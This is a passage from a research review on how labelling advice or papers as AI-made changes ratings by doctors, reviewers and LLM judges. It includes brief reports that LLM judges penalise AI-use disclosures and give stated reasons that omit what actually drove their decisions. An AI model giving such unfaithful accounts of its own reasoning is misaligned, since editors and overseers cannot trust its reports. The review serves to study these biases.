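Livaudais and Iourovitski came closest to testing the effect of an AI label directly in a small 2024 experiment, *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*. They had 73 researchers, editors and students rate reviews by humans, by AI tools and by both together. They told half the raters that AI might have been involved and asked them to identify the AI reviews. This half gave an average rating of 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.7 from the other half. Based on the published *t* statistic, the difference is about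 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for this field.

But the warning covered both AI and human reviews, without labelling any review as one or the other. People who received it had to guess, and they identified AI reviews with only 39 per cent accuracy. As in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, general suspicion may have lowered the ratings. A label effect against AI would require AI reviews to have lost more than human ones, and the published summary does not report whether they did. Livaudais and Iourovitski work for the company that developed one of the AI tools.

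A direct test would use the 2 × 2 design with people who know the paper well. An experimenter could put human and AI reviews of the same papers into a common format, as King and Worthington did for style, and randomly label each review as the work of a human expert or an AI. Each participant would rate one review, so nobody could compare labels. With about 390 ratings under each label, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a label effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Participants should judge whether the criticisms are correct separately from whether they would act on them, because a label could easily change their willingness to act without changing their judgment of correctness.

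A real conference should not put false labels on its reviews but, as with AI-use statements, it could show the true source to only a random half of the people rating them. The analysis would compare how much showing the source changes ratings of AI reviews with how much it changes ratings of human reviews. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 3,100 ratings, fewer than the 5,834 that AAAI collected.

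## Diagnoses and medical advice from AI

Experiments on peer review mostly measure opinions, because nobody can look up whether a paper deserved to be published. Medical experiments can use cases with a known diagnosis, so researchers can separately measure how highly doctors rate a piece of advice, whether they follow it, and whether their final diagnosis is right. Labeling the source of the advice may change one of these without changing the others. For example, a doctor may rate AI advice poorly but still follow it, which helps the patient only if the advice is right.

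### X-ray advice labelled as human or AI

The founding experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), involved 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Some doctors read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as performing as well as experts in the field. In fact, human experts had written all the advice and had deliberately made it wrong for two of each doctor's eight cases.

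The doctors used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how much they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and how likely they were to consult that source again. Radiologists' ratings were 0.53 points higher when the advice was labelled as human than when it was labelled as AI. Among the other doctors, the gap was 0.22 points and could be due to chance.

The experiment does not establish that radiologists minded the AI label more than the other doctors did, although Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists were averse to AI. The label's effect on ratings differed between the two groups by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22. The radiologists were better at recognising bad advice, rating it a full point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower.

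If the radiologists believed the descriptions, they had no reason under the Bayesian benchmark to rate the AI's advice lower, because both sources were described as equally good. However, two of the four questions were about the source rather than the advice, and a radiologist could sensibly prefer to consult a colleague who can answer questions.

The label made no significant difference to the final diagnoses. Whether the advice was right made a very large one:

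| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | about 90% | about 75% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | about 50% | about 38% |
| Doctors who rejected all the wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Doctors who accepted all the wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |

In the article, accuracy fell by 40.1 points for radiologists and 37.5 for the others. The levels in the first two rows follow from those drops and the shares of doctors in the last two rows.

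This experiment used the same measurement for following advice and for accuracy. Doctors said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and a doctor who rejected a wrong one counted as correct even if their own alternative was also wrong. No group worked without advice, so the 40 points are the difference in accuracy between doctors given right advice and doctors given wrong advice, not the harm that wrong advice does to a radiologist who would otherwise work alone. For example, a radiologist who would be right 70 per cent of the time unaided would gain 20 points from right advice and lose 20 from wrong advice.

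The label may still have affected whether doctors followed the advice, even though the difference was not statistically significant. For radiologists, the published estimate is compatible with odds of a correct diagnosis from slightly lower to about twice as high under the human label. But the experiment provides no evidence that doctors who thought less of the AI's advice were better protected from its mistakes.

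### Physicians who rated written answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had physicians judge the same AI answers with and without source labels. They took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had the LLM GPT-3 answer them too. Six physicians rated a mixture of the doctors' and the AI's answers blind. Three other physicians rated all the answers knowing which came from the AI. Each answer received three ratings from 1 to 3 in each condition, for a total of 3 to 9.

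| | Blind (6 physicians) | Labelled (3 physicians) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AI answers | 8.11 | 7.00 | −1.11 |
| Accuracy of doctors' answers | 8.24 | 8.12 | −0.12 |
| Completeness of AI answers | 7.23 | 6.29 | −0.94 |
| Completeness of doctors' answers | 7.43 | 7.29 | −0.13 |

Physicians who did not know the source rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally, while those who knew it rated the AI's more than a point lower on accuracy. That gap is over one standard deviation, which would be a very large label effect. The physicians who knew the source were not simply harsher about everything, since they rated the doctors' answers almost as highly as the blinded group did.

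However, the two groups were made up of different physicians, only nine in total. The published p-values are tiny because they treat the 150 answers as the sample, but adding more answers cannot show whether three physicians are typical of their profession. Each total is the sum of three ratings, so a single physician who marked every AI answer one step too low would produce nearly the whole gap. The labelled group also rated the AI answers in a separate task, before the doctors' answers. The instructions for that task asked them to validate AI-generated responses, which may have made them check the AI's answers more strictly. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it does not reliably estimate how much physicians mark AI down.

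If the bias is real, it also weakens the claim in the paper's title. That claim comes from separate experiments in which lay people trusted "low accuracy" AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. Four physicians had decided which answers were inaccurate, and all four knew that an AI had written them. If knowing this made them too strict, some of the answers that the public supposedly trusted too much were accurate.

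Physicians can clearly prefer an AI's answers when the answers are unlabelled. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (Blankson, 2026), 52 physicians ranked anonymous answers to questions from a medical forum on Reddit. GPT-4's answer beat a verified physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons. This is an effect of the text itself in favour of the AI, but it does not show that GPT-4 would beat a doctor's best work. The physicians on the forum were volunteers writing in their spare time.

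Lay people also seem to rate medical advice lower when its label mentions AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 people read identical advice under different labels. Those who thought an AI had been involved rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and said they would be less willing to follow it. The effect remained when the label also mentioned a physician, whereas the words "human-edited" had removed nearly all of it for the Russian-speaking students who read about superconductors. The label had no detectable effect on what Gaube's radiologists did, possibly because they had to commit to a diagnosis, while the lay participants only said what they would do.

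### Judging the doctor who uses AI

Doctors may value an AI's advice and still think less of a colleague who relies on it. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals read about a doctor who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was always the same, but the doctor either used no AI, used it to verify the decision, or used it as the main tool for making the decision.

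| | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's overall experience (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The drop in rated skill from 5.93 to 3.79 is about one and a half standard deviations, far more than the half point by which Gaube's radiologists lowered their ratings of the AI's advice. But the clinicians were rating the person who used the AI, while the radiologists were rating the advice itself. On average, the clinicians even considered generative AI slightly useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and a version customised for their institution more useful (4.96).

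These opinions are compatible, because a good decision is weaker evidence of the doctor's own skill if an AI made most of it, just as a hiring committee learns less about a researcher from an AI-assisted paper. This reasoning applies less well to a doctor who made the decision first and then checked it with AI, but that doctor still lost almost a point.

Yang and colleagues did not include a comparison case in which the doctor checked the decision with a colleague or a textbook. Research they cite suggests people sometimes think less of anyone who asks for advice, so part of the penalty may have nothing to do with AI. The sample was also self-selected. About 4,000 clinicians received the invitation, and 123 of those who started the survey did not finish it.

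### Accepting advice that is wrong

The opposite error is *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output with too little checking. Researchers usually test for it by planting mistakes in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the experimenters had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning.

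Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three flawed cases accounted for all of it, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the difference was probably even larger among those who read a flawed recommendation.

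The course therefore did not fully protect physicians against ChatGPT's errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also cannot show that the physicians trusted a machine more than they would have trusted a colleague, because nobody worked without ChatGPT or received the same errors from a human.

Experience seems to reduce the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the grades. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

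| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would conclude that experience hardly mattered. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation of breast imaging decisions, also found that more training protected strongly against automation bias, but it involved only 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images.

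*AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning, which might be expected to help doctors catch its errors, did not remove the effect.

### When citations seem to support the answer

Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

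The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. The benefit and the danger both show up most clearly in the questions where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
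| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. So the table shows that physicians deferred more often when a citation seemed to support CORA, but not how much of that deference the citations caused.

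A physician can check advice carefully and still follow it when it is wrong. When CORA and a physician disagreed and a citation seemed to support CORA, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84 per cent). Always switching to CORA's answer in such cases would have been a sensible rule, but a physician who followed it would have given up a right answer in the other 23.

On average, the physicians followed CORA too little. If they had copied all its answers, they would have been right 87.5 per cent of the time instead of 82.6. They accepted too much of its wrong advice and rejected too much of its right advice. Telling them to trust it more, or less, would fix one problem and worsen the other. They needed better discrimination, the ability to tell sound work from flawed work.

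### An AI classification against the evidence

In the experiments so far, doctors had to use their own medical knowledge to find an error. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, instead showed them evidence that the AI was wrong, one patient at a time. The disease and its treatment were fictitious, so nobody could rely on what they already knew.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the treatment and half as not very sensitive. For each patient, a physician decided whether to give the treatment and then learned whether the patient recovered. The classification did not predict who would benefit, since in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the treatment and 20 per cent without it.

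The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used an ineffective treatment, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

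| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Not very sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective treatment: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective treatment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless treatment: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless treatment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients far more often and thought the treatment worked better for them. Vinas and colleagues conclude that the classification outweighed the evidence.

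That conclusion is stronger for the second experiment than for the first. An average physician gave the effective treatment to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. With groups this small, a comparison of recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The physicians rated the treatment 18.5 points more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients, so someone who began with reasonable confidence in the AI could have kept it without ignoring any evidence. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been a sensible response to an unknown disease.

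Small numbers are a much weaker excuse for the belief in the useless treatment. An average physician saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients, enough to put the benefit within about 23 points of zero, yet the average ratings were 47 and 68. Some physicians may have misunderstood "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, which would lead to a rating near 70. That would explain the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients in both experiments, but not the lower ratings for other patients.

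It is unclear how much of this was trust in AI, because no group was told that its classification came from a human. In earlier experiments by the same team, ordinary internet users made the same mistake with a classification that the experimenters had not described as AI-based. The results are good evidence that physicians defer to a classification as lay people do, but weak evidence that its source matters.

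### Good advice that doctors do not use

Doctors can also leave much of an AI's good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without an LLM. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without. The LLM alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it, so those who used it missed out on nearly all of its advantage.

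Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to recover that advantage with a version of GPT-4 that analysed the case independently, compared its analysis with the physician's and listed where they disagreed. The seventy physicians scored 75 per cent without AI, 82 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, and 85 per cent when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87 per cent. The researchers credit the system's design, because GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials. Their explanation is plausible but not proven, because different physicians took part in each trial.

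When physicians saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8 per cent of the total. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 per cent better on the same tasks. Seeing it first should make people rely on it more, which helps when the AI is usually right.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had been given them, and 3 per cent when it had not. A second opinion from an AI that has already been given the doctor's answer may therefore be less independent than it appears.

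### How doctors can rate advice low and follow it anyway

An AI label can lower doctors' ratings of advice without changing their decisions, partly because a rating can move by half a point, while a doctor either accepts a diagnosis or does not. Suppose a radiologist accepts any suggestion they would rate 4 or higher out of 7, and an AI label lowers every rating by 0.5. A plausible but wrong suggestion that would be rated 5.2 coming from a colleague would be rated 4.7 with an AI label, and the radiologist would accept it either way. The label changes the decision only for suggestions that would otherwise be rated between 4 and 4.5. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that the rating gap in their study may have been too small to affect decisions.

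The two judgements also involve different comparisons. Someone who rates an AI's advice may compare it with a good colleague's, but when they decide whether to follow it, they are choosing between it and their own opinion. An emergency doctor could reasonably believe that CHEST-AI reads difficult X-rays less well than Dr. Johnson but better than they do themselves.

A doctor who distrusts AI in general still has to notice what is wrong with a particular answer. After seeing a suggested diagnosis, they may notice the features that fit it and overlook the rest. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can happen even when the doctor doesn't respect the source. In the first experiment with the fictitious treatment, physicians who rated the AI as less reliable were no less influenced by its classification, and the estimated link between their ratings and its influence was close to zero.

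Ratings may also partly reflect what doctors think a careful professional ought to say about AI. A hospital that surveyed its staff and found them sceptical would therefore learn little about whether they would catch the AI's mistakes. To find out, it would have to test them with some wrong advice and count how often they rejected it.

Even that count would not show whether they should defer less. In Gaube's experiment the advice was right in six of eight cases, so a doctor who accepted all of it would have scored 75 per cent. The radiologists scored about 80 per cent, so their own judgement improved on the advice. The other doctors scored about 66 per cent and would have done better by accepting all of it. If the advice had been right 95 per cent of the time, and the radiologists had still rejected half of the wrong suggestions and a tenth of the right ones, they would have scored about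 88 per cent and also done better by accepting everything.

But a doctor who accepts all of an AI's advice catches none of its errors, and some errors do far more harm than others. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which introduces a test of how often AI advice could harm patients, points out that high accuracy can itself make the remaining errors more likely to go unnoticed.

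## AI reviewers and the cost of disclosing AI use

LLMs learn from text written by people, including plenty about what they think of AI, so an AI judge could reproduce the opinions of AI that human reviewers and doctors bring to the work they judge. A conference that uses an AI judge in the hope of fairer decisions may not get them.

*Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how disclosing AI assistance affects ratings by people and LLMs. Each of 1,970 people rated one news article by a human writer, and about half also saw a line saying AI tools had helped create it. Two small LLMs, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, rated the same versions many times. On a seven-point scale, the line lowered ratings by 0.11 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.13 for Qwen and less than 0.15 for people.

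The LLMs also showed biases that the people did not. Without the AI disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated the article 0.14 points higher when its author seemed Black than when the author seemed Asian, and Qwen rated it 0.13 points higher for a woman than for a man. Replacing the people with these LLMs would have kept the disclosure penalty and added other biases. All of these results come from ratings of a single article, though, and both models are far weaker than those that review papers in 2026.

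### Changing only the AI-use statement

Leysen and colleagues ran the first such test on scientific papers in October and November 2026. They took 150 papers under review at ICLR 2027 and changed only the text of each paper's AI-use statement. The new statements covered six levels of AI use, and the middle four closely followed real statements.

| Level | What the statement said | Real papers at this level (of 159) |
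|---|---|---|
| No AI | The authors used no generative AI | 0 |
| Writing | AI only checked grammar and polished the text | 61 |
| Code | AI also wrote code, which the authors reviewed and ran | 37 |
| Research help | AI gave feedback on the method, implemented it and helped interpret results; the authors verified its work | 37 |
| Agent | AI planned and ran the experiments, analysed them and drafted the paper; the authors reviewed each step | 24 |
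| AI author | AI did everything, from the ideas to the text | 0 |

Three more versions of the Agent statement named the AI as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Five of the six AI reviewers were LLMs. Three came from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5). The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. All six used ICLR's scale, which runs from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept) in steps of two. Each reviewer rated every version twice. The LLMs gave only a rating one time and wrote a review before rating the other time. The experiment took 23,652 reviews and cost about $1,380.

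The statements about AI assistance had no detectable effect on ratings. Average ratings under Writing, Code and Research help were between 0.07 points lower and 0.13 points higher than under No AI, and the confidence intervals rule out a penalty of more than 0.21 points. But to save money, Sonnet and Argon were tested with only the No AI, Writing, Agent and AI author statements. They were the only LLMs that clearly penalised the unnamed agent, so the finding of no detectable penalty for code and research help comes mostly from LLMs that penalised AI use less.

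The next table gives the average change in rating compared with No AI. An asterisk marks the Agent penalties that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Every AI author penalty was significant.

| Reviewer | Agent, rating only | Agent, after a written review | AI author, rating only | AI author, after a written review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11* | | −2.42 | |
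| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19* | −0.13* | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48* | −0.32* | −0.52 | −0.43 |

For all five LLMs, the Agent penalty was smaller after a written review. The largest change was in Flash's penalty for an AI author, which fell from more than four points to half a point. Writing about a paper's strengths and weaknesses may give an LLM more to base its rating on than the statement alone. Leysen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Pro's response to an AI author moved slightly in the opposite direction.

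It is also unclear which words the reviewers reacted to. Among the statements about AI use, only the AI author statement has no line saying that the authors take responsibility. It also mentions no human checking. Part of the penalty could therefore be for missing supervision, as with the students who read about superconductors. The Agent statement includes human review of each step, but it is blunter than most real disclosures, which tend to say that AI "assisted" with the experiments. Authors who use the customary wording might face a smaller penalty than these figures suggest.

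### How a small penalty becomes a rejection

A drop of 0.19 points is small on a scale whose six ratings are two points apart. To find out whether it matters, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rates all 150 papers and the top 41 get in, matching ICLR 2026's acceptance rate of 27.4 per cent. At first, every paper carries the No AI statement. Then one accepted paper at a time gets the Agent statement and a new review, and it loses its place if it now ranks below the best rejected paper.

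AI reviewers are inconsistent and can reject a paper they previously accepted, even if its statement about AI use stays the same. The simulation therefore also gives each accepted paper a second review under No AI and subtracts the resulting rejections.

| Reviewer | Average Agent penalty | Extra share of accepted papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, most likely rating | 0.11 | 13 points |
| Sonnet, after a written review | 0.13 | 10 points |
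| Sonnet, rating only | 0.19 | 18 points |
| Argon, after a written review | 0.32 | 8 points |
| Jev, expected rating | 0.44 | 77 points |
| Argon, rating only | 0.48 | 16 points |

The figure for Sonnet after a written review was no longer statistically significant once corrected for multiple tests. Haiku, Flash and Pro each rejected at most 4 percentage points more papers with the statement than with a new review alone.

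The two columns of numbers are almost unrelated, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the best rejected paper has a rating of 6, and disclosing AI use lowers the ratings of accepted papers by 0.4 points on average. If ten accepted papers all have ratings between 6.1 and 6.3 and each would lose 0.4, disclosure would get any of them rejected. If their ratings are between 7 and 9, none would be rejected. If one of those higher-rated papers would lose 4 points and the other nine would lose nothing, the average is still 0.4, but that one paper would be rejected if its AI use were disclosed.

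The two rows for Jev come from the same reviews. Jev's most likely rating is the one of the six ratings with the highest probability. Its expected rating is the average of all six, weighted by their probabilities, so it can fall between two ratings. The Agent statement lowered the expected rating of 144 of the 150 papers but usually left the most likely rating unchanged. Many accepted papers were just above the cutoff, so if a conference used the expected rating, perhaps to avoid ties, disclosure would lead to many more rejections, even with the same reviewer.

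Ties are also a problem. When asked for just a rating, Sonnet rated only 17 per cent of the papers weak accept or better, enough to fill about 26 of the 41 places. The other 15 must have gone to papers picked at random from a large group tied at a lower rating. Sonnet's 18 points therefore apply to a conference that already fills many of its places by lottery, and the confidence interval is wide, from 7 to 33.

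The simulation also assumes that only one author discloses. If every paper lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change. In the real sample, 24 of 159 papers reported agent-like use, so an author who disclosed such use would usually be competing against papers that reported less AI use. Real conferences use several reviewers and an area chair, who could outvote an AI reviewer that penalizes agent use.

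### Labels on other kinds of text

Experiments on other texts suggest that AI judges respond to many kinds of source label. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two texts, both written by people. When the first of two short stories was labelled as written by a human and the second as written by an LLM, GPT-4o chose the first in 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 62 per cent when the labels were swapped. Gemini's figures were 83 and 61 per cent. For answers to factual questions, the shifts were only 4 and 6 percentage points, too small to be sure of with 100 pairs.

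The labels never appeared in either model's explanations of its choices, which gave reasons such as clarity or completeness instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also describes AI judges whose decisions are consistent but whose stated reasons leave out what influenced them. So even if an AI's review contains no complaint about AI use, an editor can't conclude that the AI-use statement had no effect on the rating.

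Labels can also make AI judges favour one AI over another. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's blog posts under true, false and missing labels. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45 per cent of the time without labels, 11 per cent when they carried its own name, and 51 per cent when they carried Claude's. The study used only ten blog titles, so the exact figures mean little, but changes this large are hard to dismiss. Scores for specific qualities changed much less, by 12 percentage points at most.

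The name of the AI may have mattered for scientific papers too. When Leysen and colleagues tested reviewers with named agents, the agent called ChatGPT drew the largest penalty in six of seven settings. None of the reviewers came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so the penalty could reflect a bias against a competitor. The name could also suggest a chatbot rather than a serious research tool. Nobody tested whether the differences between names were larger than chance would produce.

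*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used labels that named no model, to avoid the effects of reputation. Ten LLMs each picked 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 and then rated the selections, so no judge could recognise its own prose. Calling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model's" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it. In a second test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. An LLM that knows it helped write a paper may therefore review some qualities too generously and others too strictly.

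Human prestige can also influence AI judges. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, added invented CVs or famous names to abstracts and had four older LLMs score them. Unimpressive CVs lowered scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them, and the smallest model was the least affected. The study compared famous names with no name at all, so part of their effect could come from adding any name. Many of the detailed results also cover only abstracts whose initial scores were unusually high or low, and those scores might have moved towards the middle after any change to the prompt.

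### A preference for AI text without labels

AI judges often prefer AI-written text when nothing reveals who wrote it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs a human's abstract and an LLM's abstract for the same paper, presented them as two papers, and asked which to recommend for a literature review. When GPT-4 had written the LLM version, the LLMs chose it 78 per cent of the time and human judges 61 per cent. The gap was far larger for product descriptions, at 89 per cent against 36.

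Laurito and colleagues call this a bias only to the extent that LLMs choose AI text more often than people do, since the AI text may be better. Their estimate of the bias therefore depends on how often people chose the AI text, which they measured with only six research assistants per type of text. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that no text had a source label, so the LLMs may have preferred the AI text without recognising that an AI wrote it.

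The models don't seem to have favoured their own writing over other models' writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices. After allowing for how appealing each model's text was and how much each judge liked AI text in general, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. For paper abstracts, the estimate was slightly negative. Chae and colleagues also found no clear self-preference in blind judgements after allowing for the quality of the selections and how generous each judge was.

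Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found a similar preference for complete AI papers. They had an LLM write papers on the same topics as 100 human submissions to ICLR, and later had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro review both sets. The AI papers scored slightly higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale. The results in the AI papers were fictitious, because running the experiments would have cost too much and the LLM predicted the numbers instead. A careful person with only the manuscript might also have missed that nobody had run the experiments.

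Li and colleagues then took the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI paper and showed them to people with graduate training in computer science. These readers, who did not know which paper was which, chose the human paper in 57 per cent of judgements and the AI paper in 33 per cent. This apparent reversal rests on about 17 choices against 10, so it could easily be chance. Picking the most extreme pairs also made it more likely that the readers would disagree with the AI reviewers.

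A better test of writing style kept the science the same. When an LLM rewrote 40 per cent of a human paper, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This isn't necessarily bias, because the rewriting may have made the papers easier to follow.

The label effect and the text effect can therefore shift an AI reviewer's scores in opposite directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested in both experiments, gave unlabelled AI papers 0.14 points more than human ones and took about 0.45 points off a paper whose statement said that AI had done everything. If the two effects add up, an AI-written paper loses about 0.3 points with an honest statement and gains 0.14 if its authors hide the AI's role. This is only a rough guide, because the experiments used different papers, different instructions and slightly different scales.

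Even the smaller preference, Pro's 0.14 points, could matter. With a fixed pass mark of 6, it went with an acceptance rate of 71 per cent for AI papers and 47 per cent for human ones. For an author who only wants better prose, however, AI polishing seems to raise the rating, and disclosing the polishing does not seem to lower it.

### The incentive to say less

ICLR 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose LLM use and held them responsible for anything the LLM produced. It said it would reject, without review, papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use. The conference used detection software only to decide which papers to look at more closely, and area chairs had to find concrete evidence, such as invented references, before it acted. According to Leysen and colleagues, ICLR 2027 went further and made the disclosure statement a mandatory section, in which authors list tasks such as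 implementing methods, interpreting results or helping with proofs.

They also cite a count by Mohapatra and Pruthi, who found a statement on AI use in 64 per cent of ICLR 2026 submissions. Nearly all of these mentioned editing or polishing. A year later, none of the 160 papers that Leysen and colleagues sampled included a claim that no AI was used. Unless AI use rose very sharply in between, some of the 36 per cent of submissions without a statement probably involved undisclosed AI use.

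Disclosure is much rarer in journals. He and Bu estimate that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Many authors may have left it out without meaning to hide anything, because they thought help with grammar was not worth mentioning. The few who disclosed stood out, so any penalty for disclosing did them more harm.

Disclosing AI use can also hurt an author's reputation. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trust someone less after they disclose AI use. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people also see known AI users as less competent, as the clinicians at Johns Hopkins did with the doctor who relied on AI. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants in which a penalty for AI-generated or AI-assisted creative writing proved very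 hard to remove. Such penalties could affect a researcher long after a paper is accepted.

The simulation suggests that, for a paper that would otherwise be accepted, the Agent statement lowers the chance of acceptance by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points with the AI reviewers that clearly penalise agents. If the author hides the agent, the paper loses its place only if the conference finds out. An author who cares only about getting in therefore does better by hiding the agent whenever the risk of being caught is below about 8 to 18 per cent. Detection software would have little to find if the authors wrote the prose themselves, even if an agent had run every experiment.

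Authors can avoid the penalty without lying by being vague. Some real statements say that AI was used to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting commas or drafting the whole paper. Leysen and colleagues classified such statements at the lowest level of AI use they could describe, and an AI reviewer might do the same. The penalty therefore gives authors a reason to be vague about the kind of AI use conferences most need to know about.

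### Collecting statements without showing them to reviewers

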